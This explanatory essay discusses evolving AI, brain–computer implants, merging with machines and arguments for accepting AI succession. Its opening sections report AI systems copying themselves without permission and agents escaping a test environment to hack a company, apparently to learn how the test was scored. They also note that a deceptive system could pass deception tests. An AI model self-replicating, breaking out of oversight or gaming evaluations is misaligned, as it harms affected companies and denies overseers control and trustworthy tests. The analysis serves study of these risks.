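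Müller and colleagues' statements differ on how close AI has come to self-replication. In their April paper, according to The Brighter Side of News, they said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. In their July reply, they cited 2025 work by Pan and colleagues as showing that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit instructions. They also wrote that other systems had copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. The statements are compatible if "full" self-replication also includes finding and paying for new computers indefinitely.

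Many agents consist of a short program that sends requests to a model on a company's computers. Copying the program takes seconds, but every copy stops working if the company closes the account, much as a virus cannot reproduce without a cell. Copying the model itself would remove this dependence. For the largest models, that means moving a huge file to a computer with enough specialised chips to run it, and few such computers could run it without anybody noticing.

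A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that Boudry's argument was already out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the reader took as evidence of self-preservation and replication. METR investigated the attack and concluded in August that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can escape supervision without having evolved to. It would have started evolution in the wild only if the agents had left copies that kept running, differed from one another and passed on their differences.

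### Proposals for control

Müller and colleagues want to interrupt evolution by targeting each condition it requires. People would have to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. To control what systems inherit, developers would record where adapters and merges came from and review them before use. Routine tests for deception would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The tests carry the same risk as an imperfect scan, because a system that deceives its testers will pass. They would work best alongside methods that examine a model's internal workings, which Müller and colleagues also want developers to improve.

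They justify acting now by the precautionary principle, according to which uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led people to burn fossil fuels instead, and the air pollution caused many deaths. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about the ban than about how soon it will be needed.

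Regulators would also have to know which systems such rules cover. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is. They propose checking five properties: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its memories, tools or code persist in later versions, whether it can change them, whether anything selects among the results, and what access it has to the outside world. A simple program could have all five even if a much more intelligent chatbot lacked most of them. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of descent for high-impact agents, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision.

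## Brain implants and other proposals to merge with machines

Some of the people who build AI doubt that humans can stay ahead of it, and they propose that humans join with it instead. They use the word "merge" for three different things:

- *A physical link* connects a living brain to a computer. The joining is physical and might become cognitive.
- *Uploading* copies a brain's structure and activity into a computer, which then runs the person's mind.
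- *Everyday dependence* leaves the brain as it is, but people come to remember, decide and communicate with the help of AI. The joining is only cognitive.

Many people already depend on devices every day. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that if a man who has lost his memory relies constantly on a notebook, the notebook can be part of his mind. If they are right, a phone might qualify too, without any surgery. Physical links between brains and computers exist in medical trials, but nobody has uploaded a person. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

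### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. Its trials are medical, but Fortune reports that Musk sees them as a first step towards giving healthy people new abilities. He has long argued that AI will leave unaltered humans behind, and that the main obstacle to merging with it is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and computer. In October 2026 he predicted that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years" (quoted in El Español, *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026).

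Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason for merging in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman thought the merge could take many forms, from electrodes to close friendship with a chatbot. He also thought it had begun, arguing that phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

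These examples count against his argument. A merger prevents conflict only if both sides end up with the same goals, and a close connection doesn't guarantee that. Altman admits in the essay that he became addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward. He was closely connected to his feed, but it served the aims of the company that ran it. A faster link would only have made the same feed harder to resist. Merged people could also still come into conflict with AI systems that hadn't merged with anyone.

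Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build such a link. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company announced $252 million of initial funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. It wants to avoid implants in brain tissue by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry the signals, and it plans over decades rather than years. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them.

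The geneticist Preston Estep recommends merging with AI as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) observes that AI companies already do for their systems what theorists feared the systems would do for themselves, which includes protecting them from interference, improving them, and acquiring money, chips and electricity for them. Estep expects control to pass gradually to AI, without a rebellion, as the companies delegate this work to it. People who had merged with AI would be part of whatever ended up in control, while others might survive but would be outdone by AI at nearly everything that gives them fulfilment.

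Estep also claims that merger is "a present reality", because language models learned from human writing and reason in human concepts. This kind of merger doesn't protect anyone, because an AI could preserve everything it had learned from humanity in a world without people. His hedge works only if living people are part of the combined system, and it protects them from irrelevance only if they contribute to it. Estep thinks a superintelligence without rivals would probably have no reason to expand destructively, so by his own account irrelevance is the more likely danger.

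### How an implant reads and stimulates neurons

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, that a nearby electrode can detect. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain involved in controlling movement. Other systems rest on the brain's surface and measure the combined firing of many neurons. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* notes that this approach may disrupt less tissue and be less affected by the loss of signals from individual neurons.

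Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system that turns attempted speech into text. Their participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system works in four steps:

1. It samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filters out slow changes.
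2. It counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold of 4.5 times its typical size, and it also measures the strength of the signal.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that the man is trying to make each of 39 speech sounds, or none.
4. Language models find the most probable words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

The system therefore reads attempts to move the mouth and tongue, and it can't follow the reasoning behind what he says.

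Implants can also send information into the brain. A small current makes the neurons around an electrode fire, and the person feels a sensation that depends on where the electrode is. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues used such currents to let a paralysed man feel when a robotic hand touched something. He controlled the hand through another set of electrodes, and the sense of touch cut his median time for handling an object from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

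A touch on a finger is a very simple message, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate, or in what order, to give someone an understanding of calculus. The right pattern would probably differ between brains.

### What the trials have achieved

The participant in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He kept a full-time job and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, up from about 6 with a head-controlled mouse.

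The system got more than 99 per cent of words right when researchers gave him sentences to say. In his own conversation, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as completely correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so 99 per cent word accuracy would have made about 90 per cent of them perfect. If errors were spread evenly, 53 per cent corresponds to getting roughly 94 per cent of words right. He corrected or accepted as "mostly correct" another 39 per cent, so the system was useful to him even though its accuracy was well below its test score.

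In a separate trial, two people typed by attempting to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster participant typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* adds that this participant could still speak and the slower one could not.

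Neuralink has the most participants, more than 30 by November 2026. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the American regulator had just allowed the company to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. The implant is still experimental.

Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking the participant to select one cell after another in a grid of N cells:

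bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 196 cells, each correct selection conveys 7.6 bits. Card and colleagues' participant reached 2.9 bits a second with his implant, or about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached only 0.8 bits a second on the same grid. But with larger cells, the eye tracker was faster than the implant, at 2.6 bits a second compared with 1.7.

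Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits a second. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to Neuralink figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the 11.32 figure comes from the company's own publication and that laboratories use different tasks.

| System | People tested | Speed | Errors |
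|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at home (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words a minute | 53% of his own sentences fully correct |
| Typing with attempted finger movements (Brown University) | 2 | up to 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words, for the faster participant |
| Neuralink cursor (CHIP) | 6 set personal records | up to 11.32 bits a second | already deducted in the usual formula |
| Neuralink speech prototype (El Español) | 1 | 75 words a minute | no scientifically validated figure |

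For comparison, people type about 36 words a minute on a smartphone and speak about 160 in conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Cursor control has improved about threefold since 2017, when the best participant in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites that study and Musk's prediction that implants would exceed the record by orders of magnitude within years.

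All of these systems restore abilities that most people already have, by replacing a damaged route from the brain to the hand or mouth. Neuralink is testing a way to start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink", but a healthy person can get the same help by speaking aloud. Even a perfect speech implant, which would transform a paralysed man's life, would not benefit a healthy speaker. Trials of this kind could therefore succeed completely without showing that an implant can make anyone more intelligent.

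### Whether bandwidth is the obstacle

Musk would answer that a faster implant could exceed the speed of ordinary speech. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason to doubt that this would help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. By the same method, conversation at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second, and the speech implant that Card and colleagues tested carries about 5. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

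Zheng and Meister find similar rates even when people are only taking in information, which suggests that an implant could not get around the limit by bypassing slow muscles. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it and memorises its arrangement. Identifying one of the roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes 65 bits. An expert does this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, before making any turns. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone.

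Other neuroscientists, including Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. A person walking over rough ground adjusts dozens of muscles at once without thinking about it. An implant might therefore read movement much faster than 10 bits a second, which would be useful for controlling a robotic body, but it would not necessarily let people form ideas or make decisions any faster.

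The company Paradromics says in *Clinical Study* that its implant can transfer more than 200 bits a second. A person who can decide what to say at only 10 bits a second would leave most of that capacity unused.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system a 100-word question, reads its 1,000-word answer at 240 words a minute, and then thinks about it for ten minutes.

| Step | By voice | With a link ten times as fast |
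|---|---|---|
| Asking | 38 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Reading | 250 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Thinking | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Total | 888 seconds | 854 seconds |

The link saves her about 4 per cent of her time, and only if she can compose the question ten times as fast. Sending the answer straight into her brain wouldn't help much either unless she could also understand it faster. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that the slow part is making sense of them.

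A faster link would still help anyone whose body limits how fast they can communicate, as the rise from 6 to 56 words a minute shows. It could also shorten delays, which matter when someone is steering a machine. It might one day transmit things that are hard to put into words, such as a mental image of a face, though the motor signals in current trials don't contain such images.

### Whether the human part would still help

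In a human-AI pair, the AI could also do most of the thinking. The human would then share in its achievements, but would add to them only if the pair did better than the AI alone.

This was true in chess for a while. Two amateurs with three computers won a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can rarely correct them.

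For other tasks, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the human and to underperform it when that was the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how good today's systems are, but the pattern follows from simple arithmetic.

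Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its partner catches 6 of the 10 errors and overrules 4 of the correct answers, so the pair gets 92 right. If a better AI answers 99 correctly and the partner catches and overrules at the same rates, the pair gets only about 95, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule.

Later results were mixed. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) found that, across more than 2,000 cases, combined diagnoses from doctors and language models were more accurate than those from groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. The study used a formula to combine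 the answers, so no doctor could overrule a correct answer.

People also contribute by deciding what is worth doing, which such tests rarely measure. OpenAI's researchers still stepped in during more than half of their agents' successful longer tasks in 2026. So a person working with AI can do better than AI alone in some kinds of work, but every improvement in AI makes it harder for people to add anything. A physical link would not change this, because it would help people send corrections faster but not help them know when to make them.

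Bostrom argued that to think much faster, a person would need to upgrade nearly all of the brain's machinery for making sense of information. That would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for human-level AI. Anyone who could build one could run it outside the body, without surgery. As Hutter also argued, only the machine part of a merged mind could keep growing. If the brain and the machine part began with equal capacity and the machine part doubled every year, the brain would supply about a thousandth of the total after ten years.

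An advocate of merging might reply that the brain, though the smaller part, could choose the goals and leave the machine to pursue them, as one owner can direct a company of thousands. This works only if the machine part keeps deferring to the brain and describes its plans honestly. People would need the same from a separate AI, so merging would leave the problem of control unsolved.

### Whether the merged being would be the same person

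Chalmers listed four possibilities for human life after superintelligence: extinction, isolation from the superintelligent systems, inferiority while living alongside them, and integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. He preferred integration and thought it would probably require giving up the biological brain eventually, because neurons are too slow to keep pace. By his standard, an implant that made someone 10 per cent more intelligent would still leave her inferior to the superintelligent systems.

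Being inferior to machines may also be less bad than it sounds. Most people are not the best at anything, and millions enjoy chess even though a phone can beat them. Whether it would be tolerable depends more on how the superior systems treated people than on the difference in ability.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with machines might kill the person who does it. If a person replaces or enhances enough of her brain, the resulting being might remember her life and believe that it was her, but be someone else. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether the artificial parts would be conscious.

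Some advocates of uploading hold that a person is a pattern of information, so she survives wherever the pattern continues. But if a scanner copied Maria's brain without harming it, Maria would still be sitting in the chair while the upload also claimed to be her. The two could go on to lead different lives, so they can't both be the same person as the Maria who sat down. Having Maria's pattern is therefore not enough to make something Maria.

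Chalmers replies by proposing gradual uploading. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of Maria's brain each month with parts that worked the same way, there would never be a second Maria or a month in which she obviously ceased to exist. This is a good reply for parts that leave her thinking unchanged, but it doesn't fully cover merging, which is supposed to change how she thinks.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If Maria's memories, plans and affections continue, she keeps most of what she cares about, whether or not the later being is strictly her. A forty-year-old also thinks very differently from the child she was, and few people regard growing up as a kind of death. This reply makes moderate, gradual enhancement look acceptable. It is less convincing for the millionfold expansion Kurzweil predicts, because Maria's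 plans and affections might make up a tiny part of the resulting mind and have little influence on it.

### What an implant leaves to the next generation

Advocates often describe merger as evolution. Altman wrote that humans and AI were already in a phase of "co-evolution", in which AI affects people and people improve AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that the fusion of humans and machines may be the next stage of human evolution. But the four questions have the same answers for an implant as for Kurzweil's nanobots. A woman's children would inherit her genes but not her implant, so people with implants would not evolve as merged units, though implant designs could undergo technological evolution.

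Passing on the implant's software would achieve little at present, because a decoder is trained on the signals of one person's neurons and needs regular recalibration even for that person. Neuralink hopes to pool data from many participants so that new users need less training. That would help patients but also make their software more alike.

Everyday dependence could become heritable in the evolutionary sense only under an arrangement like Rainey's inherited devices. Uploads could meet the Darwinian conditions much more easily. An upload could copy itself along with everything it had learned, the copies could diverge, and those that made more copies would become more common. Suppose one upload in a thousand is willing to copy itself every month and the rest copy themselves once a year. After a year, each willing upload would have become 4,096 uploads and each of the others two, so about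 two-thirds of all uploads would descend from the willing ones. This would be evolution by natural selection, but among non-biological minds, and it would favour willingness to be copied over whatever had made people want to merge.

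## Whether evolution gives a reason to welcome merger or replacement

Some writers who expect machines to merge with or replace humans also think people should welcome this, and they often appeal to evolution. The claim that people should welcome it is a moral one, and it would need its own defence even if their forecasts were correct.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec made the case in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that humans depend on two kinds of inheritance, their genes and a growing body of culture kept in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will be able to evolve without human biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover". He took the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that clay crystals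 were the first hereditary material on Earth and that nucleic acids later replaced them.

In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, Moravec describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not regard this as a disaster. He thought that natural selection, which has no foresight, had produced a species with some, and that people could now use it to "guide the watchmaker's hand". He wanted them to guide evolution towards beings with even more foresight.

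The machines that Moravec expects to succeed humans would inherit human knowledge but no human genes. This alone doesn't disqualify them as descendants, since adopted children also inherit a language and a way of life without their parents' genes. The comparison with a family is weaker for the machines' behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2003) notes that Moravec expects machines to treat people as parents, and asks why "prey" would not be a likelier word for a defeated competitor. Human children care for their parents partly because of feelings that evolved in families, and machines would have such feelings only if somebody built them in.

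Moravec also thought that people would choose this future. Elon University quotes him telling the journalist Charles Platt that customers would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. Although each purchase would be voluntary, the buyers would not be agreeing to the end of the human race, just as people who buy cars haven't agreed to a traffic jam.

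### Sutton's argument for accepting succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
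2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but governments without a common ruler have still restricted some technologies, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The fourth step is doubtful among people, since the most intelligent person in a country rarely governs it, but it is more convincing when the difference in intelligence is large. Chimpanzees now survive only where humans leave them room. So the argument makes succession plausible, but not certain, if machines become far more intelligent than people.

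An inevitable event can still be bad, so Sutton needs separate reasons for welcoming succession. He says that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, and he describes AI as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust that formed stars, stars that made planets, and planets that gave rise to life. Sutton (2026) concluded in *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

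Sutton does not claim that this stage would continue natural selection. He calls it a transition from replication to design. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas engineers who understood it could change it as they liked, and AIs might then design other AIs without any replication at all. If he is right, succession would bring Darwinian evolution to an end in the leading form of intelligence. (If the designed AIs made copies that varied and competed, though, they could start evolving again.)

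Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but did not share Sutton's welcoming attitude. Sutton had suggested that people may choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were kin. He also compared AI to the Russian Revolution, arguing that someone who thought the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it.

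Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on one particular future. He also said that change should be voluntary. This condition is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who object to it.

He had made a more modest proposal at a conference in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he asked whether some AI systems might one day be more like citizens than tools, and argued that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who shared the stage, said that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This offers some reassurance about deliberate extermination, but humans have driven many species to extinction unintentionally,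 by hunting them or clearing their habitats.

### From what happens to what is good

Without the details that each writer adds, the evolutionary argument runs:

1. Evolution has produced ever greater intelligence.
2. Machines more intelligent than humans would continue this.
3. So people should welcome such machines, even if they replace humanity.

The first premise is disputed, since Gould's account suggests that only the maximum complexity of life has risen, without any general drive toward it. The second is true only if "evolution" includes design. But the conclusion would not follow even if both were true, because the premises describe what has happened and the conclusion concerns what is good. David Hume complained of this kind of jump from "is" to "ought" in 1740.

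To give a reason to welcome merger or replacement, the argument from evolution needs a premise about what is good. The premise cannot be that whatever evolution produces is good, because evolution also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. A more plausible premise is that greater intelligence is always good, but evolution then contributes nothing to the argument, because greater intelligence would be just as good if it had arisen some other way. This premise also treats intelligence as the only thing that matters. Rubin objects that there is no reason to maximise this one quality at the expense of all others, and that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges humanity to commit suicide.

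Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, had attacked such arguments in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how both kinds of feeling arose without giving any reason to prefer one to the other.

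Huxley also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest living things there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. He later argued that people can do this even though they are part of nature, using the example of a gardener who pulls up weeds although he is as much a product of evolution as they are.

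G. E. Moore took the argument further in *Principia Ethica* (1903), against Herbert Spencer, who had written that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct. Moore argued that people can sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good, and that the answer may be no. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", the question would make no more sense than asking whether bachelors are unmarried. He added that the survival of the fittest is "merely the survival of the fittest to survive".

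Later philosophers objected to this test because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Moore therefore did not prove that goodness differs from being more evolved, but he did show that equating the two requires an argument, just as it took chemistry to establish that water is H₂O.

Moore noticed that Spencer also judged conduct by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, evolution is only evidence of what is good. An advocate of succession could take the same view, but would then have to show that more intelligent beings live better lives. Comparing humans with other animals doesn't settle this, since people can enjoy music and mathematics but can also spend years dreading death.

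### The charge of speciesism

A stronger argument for accepting successors is based on what makes a life valuable, not on evolution. On this view, the value of a life depends on what it contains, such as happiness, friendship and understanding, and not on whether the being is made of cells or silicon. If machines' lives contained at least as much of these as human lives, anyone who still preferred humans would need a reason. Preferring humans just because they are human would be speciesism, a word that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 to compare the mistreatment of animals with racism.

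The best-known use of the speciesism charge against a defender of humans comes from a private argument between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk described it under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Musk told it in court to explain why he had helped found OpenAI, so he had an interest in making Page sound alarming.

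The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he witnessed such an argument between them, gives a milder version in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He also recalls the accusation of speciesism, but in his account Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Neither version comes from Page. If Tegmark's account is accurate, Page combined the argument about equal value with the much weaker one about evolution.

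The argument about equal value makes two large assumptions. The first is that the machines would be conscious. Many philosophers think the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living body, and there is no agreed test for it. If consciousness does require a living body, machines might write symphonies and run a civilisation without experiencing anything. On most accounts of what makes a life good, replacing people with such machines would destroy nearly everything of value.

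The second assumption is that value can be added up regardless of who has it, so that a gain for new beings makes up for the loss of existing ones. The main reply is that people who already exist have a claim not to be killed or pushed aside, and a replacement's happiness does not cancel it. Suppose a government replaced the whole population of Norway with the same number of slightly happier people. This would be a terrible wrong even though everyone involved is human, so objecting to replacement need not be speciesist. If machines are conscious, the equal value of their lives is a reason to treat them well, but it doesn't entitle them to replace anyone.

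This reply works less well against a slow and voluntary succession. If people had fewer children over several centuries until no humans were left, nobody would have been killed. The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a different defence in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He argued that people may be loyal to humanity without believing that humans are the most important beings in the universe. Parents may likewise put their own child first without thinking that she is objectively worth more than other children, but this doesn't permit them to harm other people's children. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify keeping humanity going, but not mistreating conscious machines.

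The uncertainty about consciousness is also a reason to avoid even a voluntary replacement, because a humanity that had died out could not reverse its decision if the machines turned out to feel nothing. A simple calculation of expected value could still favour the machines. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they are conscious, and that if they are, each of their lives is worth three human ones. A machine life would then be worth 1.5 human lives on average. But people could create such machines without dying out themselves, or could wait until they understood consciousness better. Anyone arguing for replacement rather than coexistence would have to show that there isn't room for both.

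### Evolution that removes what people value

Bostrom argued in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* that continued evolution might itself be the danger. He imagined uploaded or artificial minds that can copy themselves, and described two ways competition could remove what makes their lives worth living.

In the first, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that work efficiently but are not conscious, until no conscious part is left. In the second, the minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Humour, love, games and art take time and energy, but at present they may help people to reproduce, because wit or a good singing voice is hard to fake and so impresses partners and allies. If minds could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them, they would no longer need such displays, and those that gave them up could put that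 time and energy into copying themselves.

Even if no one disliked music, a small reproductive advantage would be enough to make minds that play it rare. Suppose that all the available computers are full, and that minds devoted entirely to competing leave 10 per cent more successors in each generation than minds that also play music. If one mind in a thousand is devoted entirely to competing at the start, half will be after about 72 generations, and only one in a thousand will still play music after about 145. With a new generation every month, this would take about 12 years.

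Bostrom's scenarios assume that the things people value are a disadvantage in competition. Selection could preserve consciousness if it helps a mind to think well, but nobody knows whether it does. Still, an advocate of letting evolution run its course would have to assume that competition will never stop favouring the things people care about, and there is no reason to expect that. Müller and colleagues fear a conflict between people and evolving AI, which is a separate danger because Bostrom's scenarios could arise even if every mind descended from a human.

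His proposed remedy was to control evolution through what he called a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a world government or something less familiar, and it might tax minds that do nothing but multiply, or support those that live fuller lives. It would have to begin before those that only multiply became too powerful to control. A singleton could also become a tyranny that no rival could remove.

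Sutton and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody is in charge of the world. Sutton takes it as a reason to accept succession, and he also opposes centralised control of AI. Bostrom thinks that in such a world, competition could eliminate everything worth preserving.

### The opposite mistake

If evolution does not make a change good, it does not make the existing human body and mind good either. Yet people often object to enhancements, such as drugs that improve memory, on the grounds that nature knows best. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) think this objection contains some truth, because the human body is extremely complicated, scientists understand it poorly, and treatments that looked promising have often done harm.

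They therefore propose a test, the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. If a proposed change would really be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved to be that way? They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer:

- *Changed trade-offs.* The trait suited the conditions in which humans evolved, but conditions have changed.
- *Value discordance.* The change would be good for people or for society but would not have helped anyone to have more descendants. Contraception is a clear case.
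- *Evolutionary restrictions.* Evolution could not produce the change, or has not had time to. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton, for example, because cells have no way of making one.

They illustrate the test with the brain, which makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. For ancestors who often went hungry, a more active brain could have meant starvation. A treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories would pass the test in rich countries, because the danger of starvation explains why humans didn't evolve that way, and plentiful food has almost removed that danger.

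A drug that lets people sleep less is harder to justify. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand its other functions. If people evolved to sleep as much as they do because of those functions, the drug could cause damage that nobody predicted.

Value discordance is the answer that matters most for the moral argument. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. In the past, an unusually compassionate person might have spared an enemy who came back to kill him, so selection may have limited compassion. But sparing enemies could be good for society, so the explanation of why the trait did not evolve is also part of the reason for wanting it.

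Evolution may also not have had enough time to spread a useful trait. By their calculation, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a mutation that made reading easier and brought a 1 per cent advantage would need about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, whereas writing has existed for little more than 5,000 years.

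Bostrom and Sandberg say that evolution is unlikely to have produced fast silicon chips, but that this lets a brain implant pass the test only if evolution could not have achieved the same effect in another way. Suppose an implant prevented its user from ever forgetting anything. Evolution might have improved memory with more or different neurons, so we would still need to explain why it did not. Perhaps forgetting helps people recover from painful events or ignore useless details. An implant for storing telephone numbers would raise fewer doubts than one that preserved every experience.

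Passing the test removes one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, but the enhancement may still be ineffective or dangerous, and even an effective one may not be worth having. The test also assumes there is a person or society for the change to benefit, so it can help someone decide whether to get an implant but has no bearing on whether machines should replace that person.

### What deliberate change can do

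Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, go further and reject the comparison of natural selection to a master engineer. They compare ordinary evolution, which they call unintentional genetic modification, with deliberate changes to human genes, and argue that constraints on selection severely limit how well it can serve human good. Deliberate modification, they argue, can remove these constraints. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* credits them with listing a dozen deficiencies of the evolutionary process, including its many poor designs and its tendency to favour survival over the best result.

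*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* recounts Buchanan's example of a poor design, the human inability to make vitamin C. Most mammals can make it, but a mutation removed the ability from the human lineage about forty million years ago. The loss would have done little harm to an animal that ate plenty of fruit, but it later caused many sailors to die of scurvy. The broken gene has since accumulated so many other mutations that no single change would repair it, and partial repairs would bring no benefit for selection to act on. A genetic engineer could in principle insert a complete working copy from another species.

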